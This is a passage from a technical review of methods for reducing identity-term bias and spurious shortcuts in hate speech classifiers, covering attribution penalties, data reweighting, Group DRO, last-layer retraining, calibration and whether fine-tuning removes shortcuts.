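With 94 minutes of annotation, REMOTE raised BERT-Large's F1 on Gab from 41.9% to 52.2%, close to the 53.8% the model reached with all the labels. Labelling the whole training set at 12 seconds a post would take about 74 hours. With the smaller BERT-Base, F1 rose from 44.5% with ten explanations to 51.1% with all forty.

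The 94 minutes understate the time needed, though, because the researchers used another 2,766 labelled Gab posts to choose the settings and decide when to stop training. Labelling those would take more than nine hours. Every method in the table used these posts too, so the comparison between methods is fair.

REMOTE also preserved more of the model's original performance than fine-tuning on all the Gab labels did. BERT-Large had an F1 of 62.0% on HatEval after REMOTE, compared with 51.3% after fine-tuning. REMOTE lost more on Stormfront, where F1 fell from 59.5% to 49.0%, but fine-tuning lowered it further, to 46.0%.

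### More accurate and more biased

Ordinary fine-tuning can raise accuracy and bias at the same time. Fine-tuning a Stormfront-trained BERT-Large on all the Gab labels raised its F1 by 12 points and its FPRD from 17.1 to 142.3. Yao and colleagues also tested BERT-Base and an older recurrent network, for a total of eight combinations of model and source corpus. Fine-tuning on all the labels raised F1 in all eight and FPRD in all except BERT-Large trained on HatEval.

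The likely reason is that Gab has its own link between identity terms and hate, which the model learned from the labels. Kennedy and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The share of news documents that their ordinary BERT wrongly flagged was almost three times as large after training on Gab as after training on Stormfront, although they used different word lists for the two. The F1 score did not reveal the problem because the test posts also came from Gab.

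Part of the increase may come from the classifier flagging more text of every kind, which tends to raise FPRD. Yao and colleagues don't report the overall false positive rate on the templates. If the sum covers 50 terms, an FPRD of 142.3 is an average gap of 2.8 percentage points per term, compared with 0.3 for the source model. The model from Stormfront may have looked fair partly because it flagged few template sentences.

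REMOTE's best result has the same weakness. The template set has about 770 harmless sentences for each of 50 terms, so two false positives on sentences with different terms would produce an FPRD of 0.5. BERT-Large with the advice alone must have flagged almost none of the harmless sentences (or, less plausibly, almost all). That is a good result if it still caught the toxic template sentences, but FPRD doesn't measure whether it did.

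### When REMOTE increased the bias

When Yao and colleagues used advice on both attributions and interactions without the labels from the rules, FPRD fell in all eight combinations. When they added those labels, F1 was higher in every case, but FPRD was lower than the source model's in only five. It rose for RoBERTa on both moves and for BERT-Base on the move from Stormfront to Gab. On that move, RoBERTa's F1 rose from 39.6% to 50.1% while its FPRD rose from 43.8 to 77.5, and BERT-Base's FPRD rose from 16.0 to 34.6. REMOTE with labels had a lower FPRD than fine-tuning on the full training set in all eight combinations. Training on labels for Gab seems to introduce some of Gab's shortcut even when the labels come from rules, and the advice seems to remove some of it.

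Individual FPRD values are less trustworthy than these counts. Each is based on three runs that began from the same source model and differed only in the order of the training data, and the paper gives no error bars for FPRD. One comparison suggests that the variation is large. When the researchers also used labels from soft matches, which added 41 matched posts, RoBERTa's FPRD fell from 97.8 to 8.6 for HatEval and from 77.5 to 19.2 for Stormfront, while F1 fell by less than a point. A few dozen extra labels of lower quality seem unlikely to remove most of the bias, so some of the difference is probably chance. Changing the attribution method also had inconsistent effects. With BERT-Base, Integrated Gradients gave a much higher FPRD than SOC for HatEval (129.5 against 49.0) and a lower one for Stormfront (12.8 against 34.6).

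Two further experiments with BERT-Base, using the advice alone, had unexpected results. One tested the two kinds of advice separately. For the model from HatEval, advice on attributions lowered FPRD from 115.6 to 39.8, advice on interactions raised it to 170.7, and both together gave 56.2. For the model from Stormfront, each kind alone gave a lower FPRD than the combination. The combination had the highest F1 for both models. Interactions improved accuracy rather than fairness here, although they are attractive in theory because they let a classifier use an identity term in context.

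The other experiment used explanations of harmless posts. These raised the HatEval model's FPRD to 175.3, while explanations of hateful posts lowered it to 56.2. One would expect explanations of harmless posts to reduce the bias most, since false alarms occur on those posts. For Stormfront, both kinds lowered FPRD. Yao and colleagues used only explanations of hateful posts in their main experiments, a choice they attribute to the different proportions of hate in the corpora.

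### Finding the words from errors

REMOTE works only if people notice the shortcut. Bose, Aletras and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamically Refined Regularization for Improving Cross-corpora Hate Speech Detection*, find the words to penalise automatically. Their method, D-Ref, corrects a classifier during its training on the source corpus, so it needs the source data that REMOTE does without. It also needs a small set of labelled target posts, about 1,000 in their experiments. After each pass through the source data, a program does the following:

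1. It averages each word's attribution over the source posts and lists the 500 words that contribute most to a prediction of hate.
2. It classifies the labelled target posts and collects the words with the highest attributions in the false positives.
3. It drops words that also have high attributions in correctly flagged target posts, as well as words that are not among the 500.
4. It repeats these steps for false negatives, using the words that contribute most to a prediction of non-hate.
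5. In the next pass, it adds the squared attributions of the remaining words to the loss.

One false positive in the target data was "Women are goddesses". D-Ref may still leave the word "women" alone, because its third step spares words that help the classifier catch real hate. Bose and colleagues list the words D-Ref extracted when they moved a model from HatEval to Dynamic, a collection of posts that annotators wrote to be hard for classifiers. The lists include "females", "feminist", "africans", "refugee" and "migrants", but neither "women" nor "immigrants", the two groups that HatEval is about. The third step is reasonable because identity terms are often necessary for recognising hate, but it means D-Ref would tend to miss those that also cause false alarms in harmless posts.

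The lists also suggest that the penalty doesn't remove reliance quickly. "Feminist" was among the words behind false positives after all six passes, although the program had penalised it from the second pass onwards.

Identity terms also caused some false negatives, such as "lgbt" and "foreigners" for the HatEval model, and "asian" and "lesbian" for a model trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets. The classifiers treated these words as signs of a harmless post, probably because their training data contained little hate against these groups.

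Bose and colleagues tested all six transfers from one dataset to another among HatEval, Dynamic, and Waseem and Hovy's tweets. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the hateful and the harmless class. The ranges in the table cover three attribution methods.

| Training | Average macro-F1 over six moves |
|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 57.3% |
| Kennedy and colleagues' penalty, two versions of the word list | 54.3% and 56.0% |
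| Penalty on combined fixed lists | 57.6% to 58.8% |
| D-Ref | 58.4% to 58.9% |
| D-Ref with the fixed lists added | 58.8% to 59.0% |

Kennedy and colleagues' method did worse than no penalty at all, but fixed lists of identity terms can't be the main problem, because the combined lists did better than plain BERT when Bose and colleagues penalised them through other attribution methods. D-Ref's average advantage over the combined lists is at most 1.3 points, and with one attribution method there was none. Scores for a single move to a new domain typically varied by one to five points between runs.

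None of these baselines trains directly on the 1,000 labelled target posts, which would be the obvious way to use them. Results from Shubeli and colleagues suggest how much this might help, although they used different datasets and a different measure. Fine-tuning a source model on 1,000 human labels from the target raised average AUC from 0.672 to 0.852.

Macro-F1 measures transfer, and it can improve without any change in how a classifier treats identity terms. For example, it rises if a model stops flagging harmless posts about football. Bose and colleagues don't report FPRD or any other measure of identity bias for D-Ref.

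In *Domain Classification-based Source-specific Term Penalization for Domain Adaptation in Hate-speech Detection*, the same team (Bose, Aletras and colleagues, 2022) no longer needed target labels to choose the words. They trained a simple bag-of-words model to distinguish source posts from unlabelled target posts, then penalised words that marked a post as coming from the source and had high attributions. For Waseem and Hovy's tweets, these included "football", "sports" and "commentary", the kind of topic words that Wiegand and colleagues had identified in that dataset. Average macro-F1 was 60.5%, compared with 58.1% for a BERT model that had also seen the unlabelled target text.

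Penalising a fixed list of identity terms reached 59.9% in the same experiment, but most of the gain came from one transfer, from Dynamic to Waseem and Hovy's tweets, where macro-F1 rose from 61.4% to 70.3%. Dynamic contains hate against many different groups, which Bose and colleagues suggest is why penalising identity terms helped so much there.

### Rules and labels from language models

Later work has automated more of the process. In *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026) penalise the quarter of the words in each text that have the highest attributions during training, without using a word list or target data. When they trained on reviews and tested on tweets, the gap between source and target F1 was 24.4 points, compared with 26.1 when they penalised random words, a difference about the size of the spread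 between runs. They also found no meaningful correlation between how much the attributions changed between domains and how badly the move went. These results are for sentiment classifiers. In a hate speech classifier, the words with the highest attributions would often be slurs, so the same penalty could suppress good evidence.

*Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (Zhao, Patwa and colleagues, 2025) trains a new model instead of correcting an existing one. The model divides its internal representation of a post into parts for the writer's motive, the group, the style and the platform, and its final classifier uses only the motive. Average macro-F1 was 0.81 when the training and test posts differed in whether they expressed hate openly or by implication. That score measures transfer between styles, not whether the model flags harmless posts about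 a group less often.

The patterns in *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) come closest to REMOTE's rules, but a language model writes them. It reads samples of the training texts without their labels and proposes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. UNMASK keeps a pattern only if it is linked to a label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then edits texts to remove the pattern while preserving their meaning. If the classifier's probability for the linked label drops, the classifier relies on the pattern. REMOTE has no such test, because it takes the heat-map as evidence of what the model uses.

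The program found ten patterns in the comments that Borkan and colleagues released. Six contained identity terms, which together covered all eight identities in the data except "male" and "female". A search for the single words most closely tied to toxicity found only insults. Ravuru and Srivastava then retrained BERT's last layer on comments balanced by label and by these patterns. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

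Another correction method trains the classifier alongside a simple model that sees only the patterns. Compared with the same method using the single-word list, accuracy was higher on harmless comments about each of the eight identities but lower on toxic ones, so the classifier produced fewer false alarms but missed more abuse. These experiments used the same kind of comments for training and testing, so it is unknown how well the corrections would carry over to a new domain.

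Language models can also supply the labels. In Shubeli and colleagues' study, Meta's LLaMA-3 (2024, 8 billion parameters) labelled posts from the target domain, and a BERT model already trained on the source domain learned from LLaMA-3's high-confidence labels. This raised average AUC from 0.672 to 0.861 without human labels from the target domain. Adding 2,000 human labels raised it to 0.914, though the researchers picked the best variant for each pair of datasets after seeing the test results. The best single method of choosing posts for people to label, used for every pair, reached 0.906.

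The labels may introduce new bias. On HateXplain, 35.2% of LLaMA's confident labels disagreed with the human ones, and in 99% of those cases LLaMA labeled a post hateful when the human label was non-hateful. Some of the disagreement may come from the human labels, since the researchers counted posts without a majority among annotators as non-hateful. They measured only AUC over all posts, so it isn't clear whether the errors were more common in posts that name a group. They recommend evaluating such a classifier separately for different groups and dialects before deploying it.

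Adaptation doesn't always produce more false alarms. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) reports that language models fine-tuned on hate speech from Southeast Asian social media became more precise on functional tests, although they did worse in Malay, Thai and Indonesian.

Shubeli and colleagues' results on HatEval show that testing a model on data similar to what it was adapted on can overstate its performance. Tweets with certain hashtags or terms have different rates of hate in HatEval's official training and test sets, so for their main experiments the researchers took both the adaptation posts and the test posts from the official training set. BERT, adapted with LLaMA's labels and 2,000 human ones, reached an AUC of 0.871 when it had first been trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets and 0.865 when it had first been trained on HateXplain. On the official test set, the same procedure gave 0.657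 and 0.683. LLaMA, which had not trained on the human labels, fell only from 0.799 to 0.763. The adapted BERT models had apparently learned links between particular words and hate that held in the official training set but not in the official test set.

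## Changing the data, the training groups or the representation

How well an attribution penalty works depends on how accurate its attributions are. Developers can avoid using attributions by changing the training texts, giving rare kinds of text more influence on training, or removing identity information from the network's internal representation.

### Adding or reweighting harmless examples

The shortcut arises from a shortage of harmless texts that mention a group, so the obvious remedy is to add some. In the invented corpus of 10,000 posts, the odds of hate are 1 for posts with the identity term and 1/13 for the others. Adding 1,200 harmless posts with the term would lower the odds for posts with the term to 100 to 1,300, also 1/13, and a logistic model would then give the term zero weight.

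Dixon and colleagues took their harmless text from Wikipedia articles because harmless comments containing the terms were rare, and finding enough could have cost too much. This choice assumes that what a model learns about "gay" from an encyclopaedia also applies to arguments between commenters. The assumption seems to have held in part on the template sentences, where the added text reduced the differences in false positive rates between terms. The corresponding total for false negative rates also fell, from 36.73 to 30.73. But a network can tell an article from a comment by its style, so it might learn only that "gay" is harmless in articles.

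Reweighting needs no new text. The developer sorts the training examples into groups by identity and label, and gives each example the weight N / (G × n_g), where N is the number of examples, G the number of groups and n_g the size of the example's own group. The invented corpus has four groups, of 100, 100, 700 and 9,100 posts. Their weights are 25, 25, 3.6 and 0.27, so each group has the same total weight and the term no longer predicts the label. But hateful posts now carry half of the weight, both among posts with the term and among posts without it, so a model whose only input is this term would give every post a 50% probability of being hateful, although only 8% are.

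Balancing groups can also put too much emphasis on a rare group. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested balancing on MultiNLI, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Words such as "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction in this data. Balancing lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8%, although it brought gains of 24 and 36 points on two image tasks.

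### Filtering the training data

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reported an early negative result for methods that had worked on other language tasks. The study used 86,000 tweets, 32,000 of them toxic, and RoBERTa-large as the classifier.

One method trains the classifier together with a simple model whose only input is how often words from a list occur. The classifier gains little by learning what the simple model already predicts, so it should learn to use other evidence. The developer discards the simple model after training. The other methods keep a third of the training tweets. AFLite drops tweets that simple classifiers label correctly, and DataMaps sorts tweets by how confident the classifier was in the correct label during training.

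| Training | F1 on all tweets | FPR on harmless tweets with identity terms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3% | 10.2% |
| With a simple model of swear words | 85.6% | 14.0% |
| With a simple model of swear words, slurs and identity terms | 86.9% | 11.2% |
| Random third | 92.2% | 9.3% |
| AFLite third | 91.9% | 11.3% |
| Hard third (DataMaps) | 92.6% | 6.3% |
| Easy third (DataMaps) | 91.9% | 5.9% |

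Training with a simple model lowered accuracy and did not reduce false positives on identity terms. But this wasn't a fair test of the idea. A simple model based only on neutral identity terms was 63% accurate, too inaccurate to use, so the method mainly discouraged reliance on swear words. The classifier may have compensated by relying more on other words, including identity terms.

Filtering worked better than the paper's conclusions suggest. Training on the hard third cut the false positive rate by almost four points with no loss of F1. The strength of the link between identity terms and toxicity in the training data did not predict the errors well. The link was stronger in the easy third than in the full data (a correlation of 0.077 instead of 0.045), yet training on the easy third gave the lowest false positive rate of all. F1 on tweets with identity terms fell from 89.8% to 86.8%, so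 this classifier must have missed more of the toxic ones.

Zhou and colleagues had more success correcting labels, but only for dialect. They used GPT-3 to rewrite African American English tweets labelled toxic as white-aligned English, and changed the label to non-toxic if a classifier found the new version harmless. Relabelling 954 of the 8,260 tweets lowered the false positive rate on tweets in the dialect from 16.8% to 12.7%. They warn that this approach does not work for identity terms, since replacing a minority group with a majority group would "drastically change the denotational meaning of the sentence".

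### Swapping identities

Counterfactual augmentation copies each training text, replaces the identity term with another and gives the copy the original label. "Muslim" and "Christian" then appear in the same sentences with the same labels, so neither predicts hate better than the other.

Swapping identity terms equalises the groups, but it doesn't weaken the link between hate and the presence of a group name. Suppose 50% of 200 posts about Muslims and 10% of 200 posts about Christians are hateful. If every post gets a copy that names the other group, the rate becomes 30% for both. The shortcut is then weaker for "Muslim" but stronger for "Christian". In Wang and colleagues' comparison, swapping reduced individual unfairness but widened the gaps in error rates.

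The copied label is wrong whenever the swap changes whether the text is hateful. Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, give the example "Artists are parasites", which is not hate speech because artists are not a protected group. The same sentence about immigrants is hate speech. Swaps between two protected groups can also fail if the sentence depends on a stereotype about one of them, such as the claim that Jews run Hollywood. Swaps can distort factual statements too. One harmless comment in Surana's test data says that police shoot white people about half as often as Black people. Exchanging the groups reverses the claim, and a reader could take the new version as an attempt to deny racism. A swap is safest when both groups are protected and the rest of the sentence would mean much the same about either, as in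 "I love [identity]".

Calabrese and colleagues avoided copying labels by building new posts from parts. They took hateful and harmless expressions from annotated posts, along with the names of protected and unprotected groups, and combined them so that each group occurred equally often with each expression and each label. The combination determines the label, so a dehumanising comparison is hateful only if its target is protected. Language models turned the combinations into 364,261 posts, including some that people would be unlikely to write.

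Their experiments suggest that a classifier can also associate an attack too closely with its usual targets. After training on the original posts, Google's language model Gemma-2-9B recognised "should be shot" as a threat in a post about lesbians but missed it in a post about Indigenous Australians. Replacing 75% of the training data with balanced posts raised F1 on new combinations of groups and expressions from 46.2% to 49.2%, but performance on the original kind of post dropped by 12%. The drop was under 2% for a version of the model that also marked which words named the target and which attacked it.

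The gain is small, and a manual check found that only about 76% of the labels in the benchmark were correct. The F1 score is an average over eight tests, so it mixes false positives with missed hate. In two of the tests, every post was harmless, and most of them rejected or criticised someone else's hateful remark. Plain classifiers improved on these tests, but the models that marked the words got worse, because they had become more likely to classify posts as attacks.

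### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a group that makes up 1% of the data has about 1% of the influence. Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min over θ of [ max over g of L_g(θ) ]

θ stands for the network's weights, and L_g is the average loss on group g, such as harmless comments that mention Muslims. Switching abruptly from one worst group to the next makes training unstable, so the algorithm gives each group a weight q_g and changes it gradually:

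q_g ← q_g × exp(η L_g), then divide by the sum of all the weights

The network then takes a step that reduces the weighted loss, Σ q_g L_g. Suppose there are two groups, harmless comments with an identity term and all other comments, and the step size η for the weights is 0.5. At first both weights are 0.5 and the losses are 1.2 and 0.2. The first weight becomes 0.5 × e^0.6 = 0.91 and the second becomes 0.5 × e^0.1 = 0.55. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.62 and 0.38. The table continues the example with invented losses.

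| Step | Loss, harmless with identity term | Loss, all others | Weight, harmless with identity term | Weight, all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

The weight of the harmless comments with the term grows while their loss is higher than that of the other comments, and falls when it is lower. Fixed weights based on group size cannot adjust this way.

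Group DRO has two demanding requirements: an identity label for every training text, and some limit on how closely the network fits its training data. Without that limit, a large network can memorise all the data, which brings every group's loss close to zero and leaves nothing to rebalance. On photographs of celebrities, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with either ordinary training or Group DRO. A strong penalty on large network weights raised the Group DRO result to 86.7%. For BERT on MultiNLI, such a penalty didn't help, but stopping training early did. Worst-group accuracy was then 77.7% with Group DRO and 66.0% without it.

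*Just Train Twice* (2021) removes the need to label identities in the training set, though it still uses a small validation set with identity labels to choose its settings. The developer trains an ordinary model, then a second one with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. This assumes that a model with a shortcut makes its mistakes where the shortcut fails, for instance on harmless comments about gay people. But a good model's predictions will also differ from the labels on comments that annotators mislabelled, and Zhou and colleagues found many mislabelled tweets in their data. The second model may therefore learn from bad labels as well as from rare groups.

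### Retraining only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) introduces Deep Feature Reweighting. The developer takes an ordinary trained network and replaces its last layer, which turns the internal features into a decision, leaving the rest unchanged. The developer trains the new layer on a small dataset in which all groups are the same size.

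This can work only if the network has already learned the right features. Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether it had, using pictures of waterbirds and landbirds whose backgrounds matched the type of bird in 95% of the training images. The network's worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% when they replaced the background with plain grey. Even when the background had matched in every training image, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. The network had learned to recognise the birds but relied too much on the background.

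They also compared methods on CivilComments-WILDS, with its 16 combinations of identity and toxicity label.

| Method | Identity labels used | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 55.6% | 92.1% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set | 69.3% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 69.9% | 88.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation set | 70.1% | 87.2% |

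The three corrections have worst-group accuracies too close to rank, but last-layer retraining takes much less compute than the others. Higher worst-group accuracy does not necessarily mean fewer false alarms. About nine in ten of the comments are harmless, so when average accuracy falls by five points while the worst group improves, the classifier is probably flagging more harmless comments overall.

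Retraining the last layer can make a classifier use identity information less without removing that information from the network. Suppose a simplified classifier has two internal features, m for "mentions gay people" and a for "attacks somebody", each either 0 or 1. The original last layer computes −3 + 2.5m + 3a, which gives a harmless comment about gay people a 38% probability of being toxic. The new layer computes −3 + 0.5m + 5a, which lowers this to 8%, while an attack on gay people still gets 92%. The value of m is the same as before, so anyone could train another layer on the same features to find the comments that mention gay people, and later training could raise the weight of m again.

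The method also depends on which features reach the last layer. If a network has a single feature that is high both for attacks and for the word "gay", no choice of last-layer weights can separate the two. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) found that networks sometimes discard useful information before the last layer. Training the new classifier on selected features from all layers improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

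More recent work corrects the classifier without any identity labels. UNMASK balances the data by patterns that a language model proposes. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) find the groups from the positions of the texts in the network's feature space. They compute the average position of each class, then look for texts that lie closer to the other class's average than to their own. A harmless comment may lie among the toxic ones because it names a group. For each class, they average these misplaced texts and the remaining texts separately, then take the midpoint of the two averages so that both kinds have equal influence. They then learn to rescale the features so that each text moves towards its class's midpoint, and train a new last layer on the rescaled features.

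On CivilComments-WILDS, this method raised worst-group accuracy from 57.1% to 79.5%, about nine points above last-layer retraining with identity labels. It took a few seconds once the features were available. Average accuracy fell from 92.3% to 87.2%, so the same doubt about false alarms applies. The method also assumes that the spurious feature is stronger than the valid one. If it is weaker, the misplaced texts may just be difficult to classify.

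### Removing identity from the representation

Adversarial training tries to remove the information that last-layer retraining leaves in place. Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024), in *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, attached a toxicity classifier and several identity classifiers to the same BERT encoder. The identity classifiers learn to recognise groups as well as they can, while the encoder learns to make that harder:

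θ ← θ − η (∂J_tox/∂θ − λ ∂J_id/∂θ)

Here θ is the encoder's weights, η is the step size, and J_tox and J_id are the losses of the toxicity and identity classifiers. A positive λ reverses the usual update for the identity loss because of the minus sign in front of it, so the encoder changes to increase that loss, whereas a negative λ trains the encoder to keep identity information.

Schäfer and colleagues used this to treat three levels of identity differently. In their main model, they kept the information that a comment mentions a group, but tried to remove information about the kind of group, such as religious or ethnic, and the specific group. This fits the idea that a sound classifier should detect that a sentence has a target but treat most targets alike.

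The correction didn't reduce accuracy. F1 for toxicity was 0.64 with and without it, compared with 0.55 when they masked words associated with the identities. To test performance on unfamiliar groups, they removed all comments about religion from the training data. F1 on comments about religion was then 0.57 for the ordinary model, 0.58 for the main corrected one and 0.59 for a simpler version that removed only the specific identity. They trained each model once, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. They also didn't report false positive rates for harmless comments about each group.

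The main model probably didn't remove much identity information. Its identity classifier had an average F1 of 0.08 over 24 identities, compared with 0.07 for the ordinary model, which had no correction. Training the encoder to detect that a comment mentions some group apparently made it encode more about which group it was, and the correction only offset this. The simpler version lowered the score to 0.05. Even a low score is weak evidence of removal, because these identity classifiers had a single layer and a more powerful one might still recover the groups.

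*Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) proposes a method that needs neither identity labels nor a word list. It uses the entropy of BERT's attention weights, which measures how widely the representation of each word draws on its context:

H_i = −Σ a_ij ln a_ij, summed over all words j

a_ij is the share of word j in the representation of word i. In a text of four words, equal shares of 0.25 give an entropy of 1.39, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17. In the paper's illustration, the representation of "girl" draws mostly on the word itself and so has low entropy. The method adds a term to the training loss that favours high entropy for every word, on the assumption that the classifier will then judge words more by their context.

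The method's advantage is that it can affect identity terms nobody thought to list. But wide attention doesn't guarantee that a prediction depends on context. It also spreads information about "gay" to the representations of the surrounding words, and the classifier could still use that information to raise the score of every sentence with the word. The method also doesn't distinguish "gay" from slurs, which are often good evidence of hate speech by themselves.

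### Scores that moderators can rely on

Many platforms let a classifier decide the clear cases and send uncertain ones to people. This works only if the scores reflect how likely the classifier is to be right. Surana's 2026 study tested whether they do under ordinary training, reweighting and Group DRO, using DistilBERT and 160,000 training comments.

Calibration error is the average gap, across bins of comments with similar scores, between the mean score and the actual share of toxic comments. If a bin's mean score is 0.8 but only 60% of its comments are toxic, its gap is 0.2. The table gives this error for background comments, which mention no identity, and how much larger it was for comments about white and Black people. A low BPSN AUC suggests that the classifier mistakes non-toxic comments about the group for toxic ones.

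| | Ordinary | Reweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, all comments | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| BPSN AUC, gay people | 0.801 | 0.917 | 0.896 |
| BPSN AUC, Muslims | 0.823 | 0.910 | 0.894 |
| Calibration error, background | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
| Additional error, white people | 0.077 | 0.232 | 0.017 |
| Additional error, Black people | 0.085 | 0.230 | 0.027 |
| Harmless comments about gay people scoring above 0.9 | 0.0% | 6.4% | 3.2% |

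Both corrections improved the ranking of harmless comments about every group. But reweighting roughly tripled the additional calibration error for comments about white and Black people, and Group DRO reduced the differences between groups only by making the scores unreliable for all of them. The percentages in the last row correspond to about six and three comments, respectively.

The calibration figures for small groups need some caution, because chance differences within a bin count as errors and don't cancel out. Surana's largest gap for the ordinary model, 0.134 for comments about Jews, comes from 83 comments in 15 bins. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier could plausibly show an error of around 0.1 on so few comments. The increase for white people after reweighting is more convincing, because it comes from comparing models on the same 276 comments.

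Small batches may also have made group DRO work poorly here. The method is supposed to give more weight to the groups that do worst, but even after Surana reduced the step size to stabilise it, 83% of the group weight remained on background comments. Each batch had only 16 comments, so most batches would have contained none from the rarer groups. If a group's weight grows only when its comments appear in a batch, the background gains weight because it is common.

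Corrections after training didn't repair the scores. Temperature scaling divides all of a model's raw outputs by the same number, but the best number for each of the three models was 1, which leaves the outputs unchanged. A separate threshold for each identity hardly helped the ordinary model either. The difference in error rate between comments about white people and the background went from 19.9 to 19.7 percentage points, and for comments about Muslims it grew from 9.3 to 11.2.

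Abstention, in which the classifier leaves its least confident decisions to people, worked well on average for the ordinary model. Its error rate fell from 5.35% to 0.75% when it decided only the 70% of comments it was most confident about. When the model trained with Group DRO abstained, its error rate on the comments it still decided rose, because its more confident decisions were no more likely to be correct than its less confident ones.

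Even with the ordinary model, the benefit was uneven. At 70%, the difference in error rate between comments about Muslims and the background had fallen to 3.7 points, but for comments about white people it was still 11.4 points. Many of the mistakes about white people were made with high confidence, so they never reached a moderator. The harmless comment about police shootings scored 0.68 under ordinary training, 0.99 after reweighting and 0.98 with Group DRO. A platform that sent only comments with uncertain scores to moderators might have caught the mistake under ordinary training, but not after reweighting or with Group DRO.

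## What further training does to the shortcut

Researchers usually test a correction right after applying it, but developers often keep training the classifier. A platform may fine-tune a downloaded model on its own posts, or update last year's model with this year's data. This further training might remove a shortcut if the new data are cleaner, or undo a correction if they reward the shortcut.

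The invented corpus of 10,000 posts illustrates the simplest case. A logistic model trained on it gives the identity term a weight of 2.56. If the developer then trains the model only on posts without the term, the weight stays at 2.56 however many new posts there are, because a word's weight changes only in response to posts that contain it. The result is different if the new data include 1,000 posts with the term, 80 of them hateful, and hate is equally common in the other posts. The model scores all 1,000 at 50%, so the hateful ones push the weight up by 40 in total and the harmless ones push it down by 460. The weight falls until the term no longer predicts hate.

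Further training can also undo a correction. A penalty with α = 1 reduced the weight to 0.20. If the developer removes the penalty and continues training on the same corpus, the weight returns to 2.56, because a logistic model has only one best solution for this data. A neural network has many solutions that fit its data about equally well, so the one it reaches can depend on where it started.

### Fine-tuning on clean images

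In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023), Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues studied whether fine-tuning removes a shortcut from image classifiers. An intervention, in their terms, changes only one property of the input, such as the background of a photograph. A model is invariant to an intervention if the change does not raise its average loss. Two models are mechanistically similar, meaning they use the same mechanisms, if they are invariant to the same interventions. For hate speech classifiers, one intervention could be to replace "Muslims" with the name of another religious group. If this raises one classifier's loss but not another's, the two use different mechanisms.

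Lubana and colleagues then relate mechanisms to the network's weights. The straight path between two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂, is

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, for t from 0 to 1

At t = 0.5, every weight is the average of its two values. The models are linearly connected if the loss along the path never exceeds the weighted average of the losses at its ends:

L(θ(t)) ≤ (1 − t)L(θ₁) + tL(θ₂)

If two networks have losses of 0.1 and 0.2, a loss above 0.15 halfway between their weights, such as 0.9, is a barrier. Reordering a network's neurons changes its list of weights but not its predictions, so the researchers also match the neurons of the two networks and check whether the barrier disappears.

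They conjecture that if a barrier remains, the two models must use different mechanisms. They prove this only for a simplified case with one hidden layer, and support it with experiments on larger networks. They also cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning usually leaves a network linearly connected to its starting point. Even if the conjecture is true, this doesn't show that fine-tuning preserves the mechanism, because models without a barrier between them can still use different mechanisms. For example, logistic models have a convex loss, so no straight path between two of them has a barrier, whatever weights they give the identity term. The claim that fine-tuning preserves shortcuts therefore depends on the experiments.

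In the main experiment, the researchers added a small box to pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes of object, and the box's position indicated the correct class. They trained a standard image network on 47,500 pictures, 60% of which had the box, and then fine-tuned it on 2,500 pictures without boxes. The table gives the network's accuracy on four versions of the test pictures. In the last version, they replaced each picture with one from another class but left the box where it was, so a network that ignored the box would match the box's class only about 10% of the time.

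| Further training | No box | Box in the correct position | Box in a random position | Picture replaced, box kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Last layer first, then the whole network | 70.6% | 88.1% | 21.0% | 70.7% |
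| Lubana and colleagues' remedy | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

Fine-tuning on clean pictures left the shortcut almost intact. The network's accuracy on clean pictures was about 76%, so a developer who tested only on those would not have noticed the problem. With the box in a random position, accuracy fell to 24% or less.

The result depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. In a longer experiment, with 100 passes through clean data, networks fine-tuned at a small or medium rate generally stayed linearly connected to their starting point and kept using the box. A large rate produced a barrier and a network that no longer relied on the box. But large steps also destroy much of what the network has already learned, and accuracy was poor with only 2,500 clean pictures. Training from scratch on those pictures gave 47.5% accuracy.

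Even a small learning rate changed the network's mechanism in one case, when every picture in the original training data had a box. That network had learned no features it could use on clean pictures. A network that has learned both the shortcut and the sound features can fit the clean data without giving up the shortcut.

### Forcing a change of mechanism

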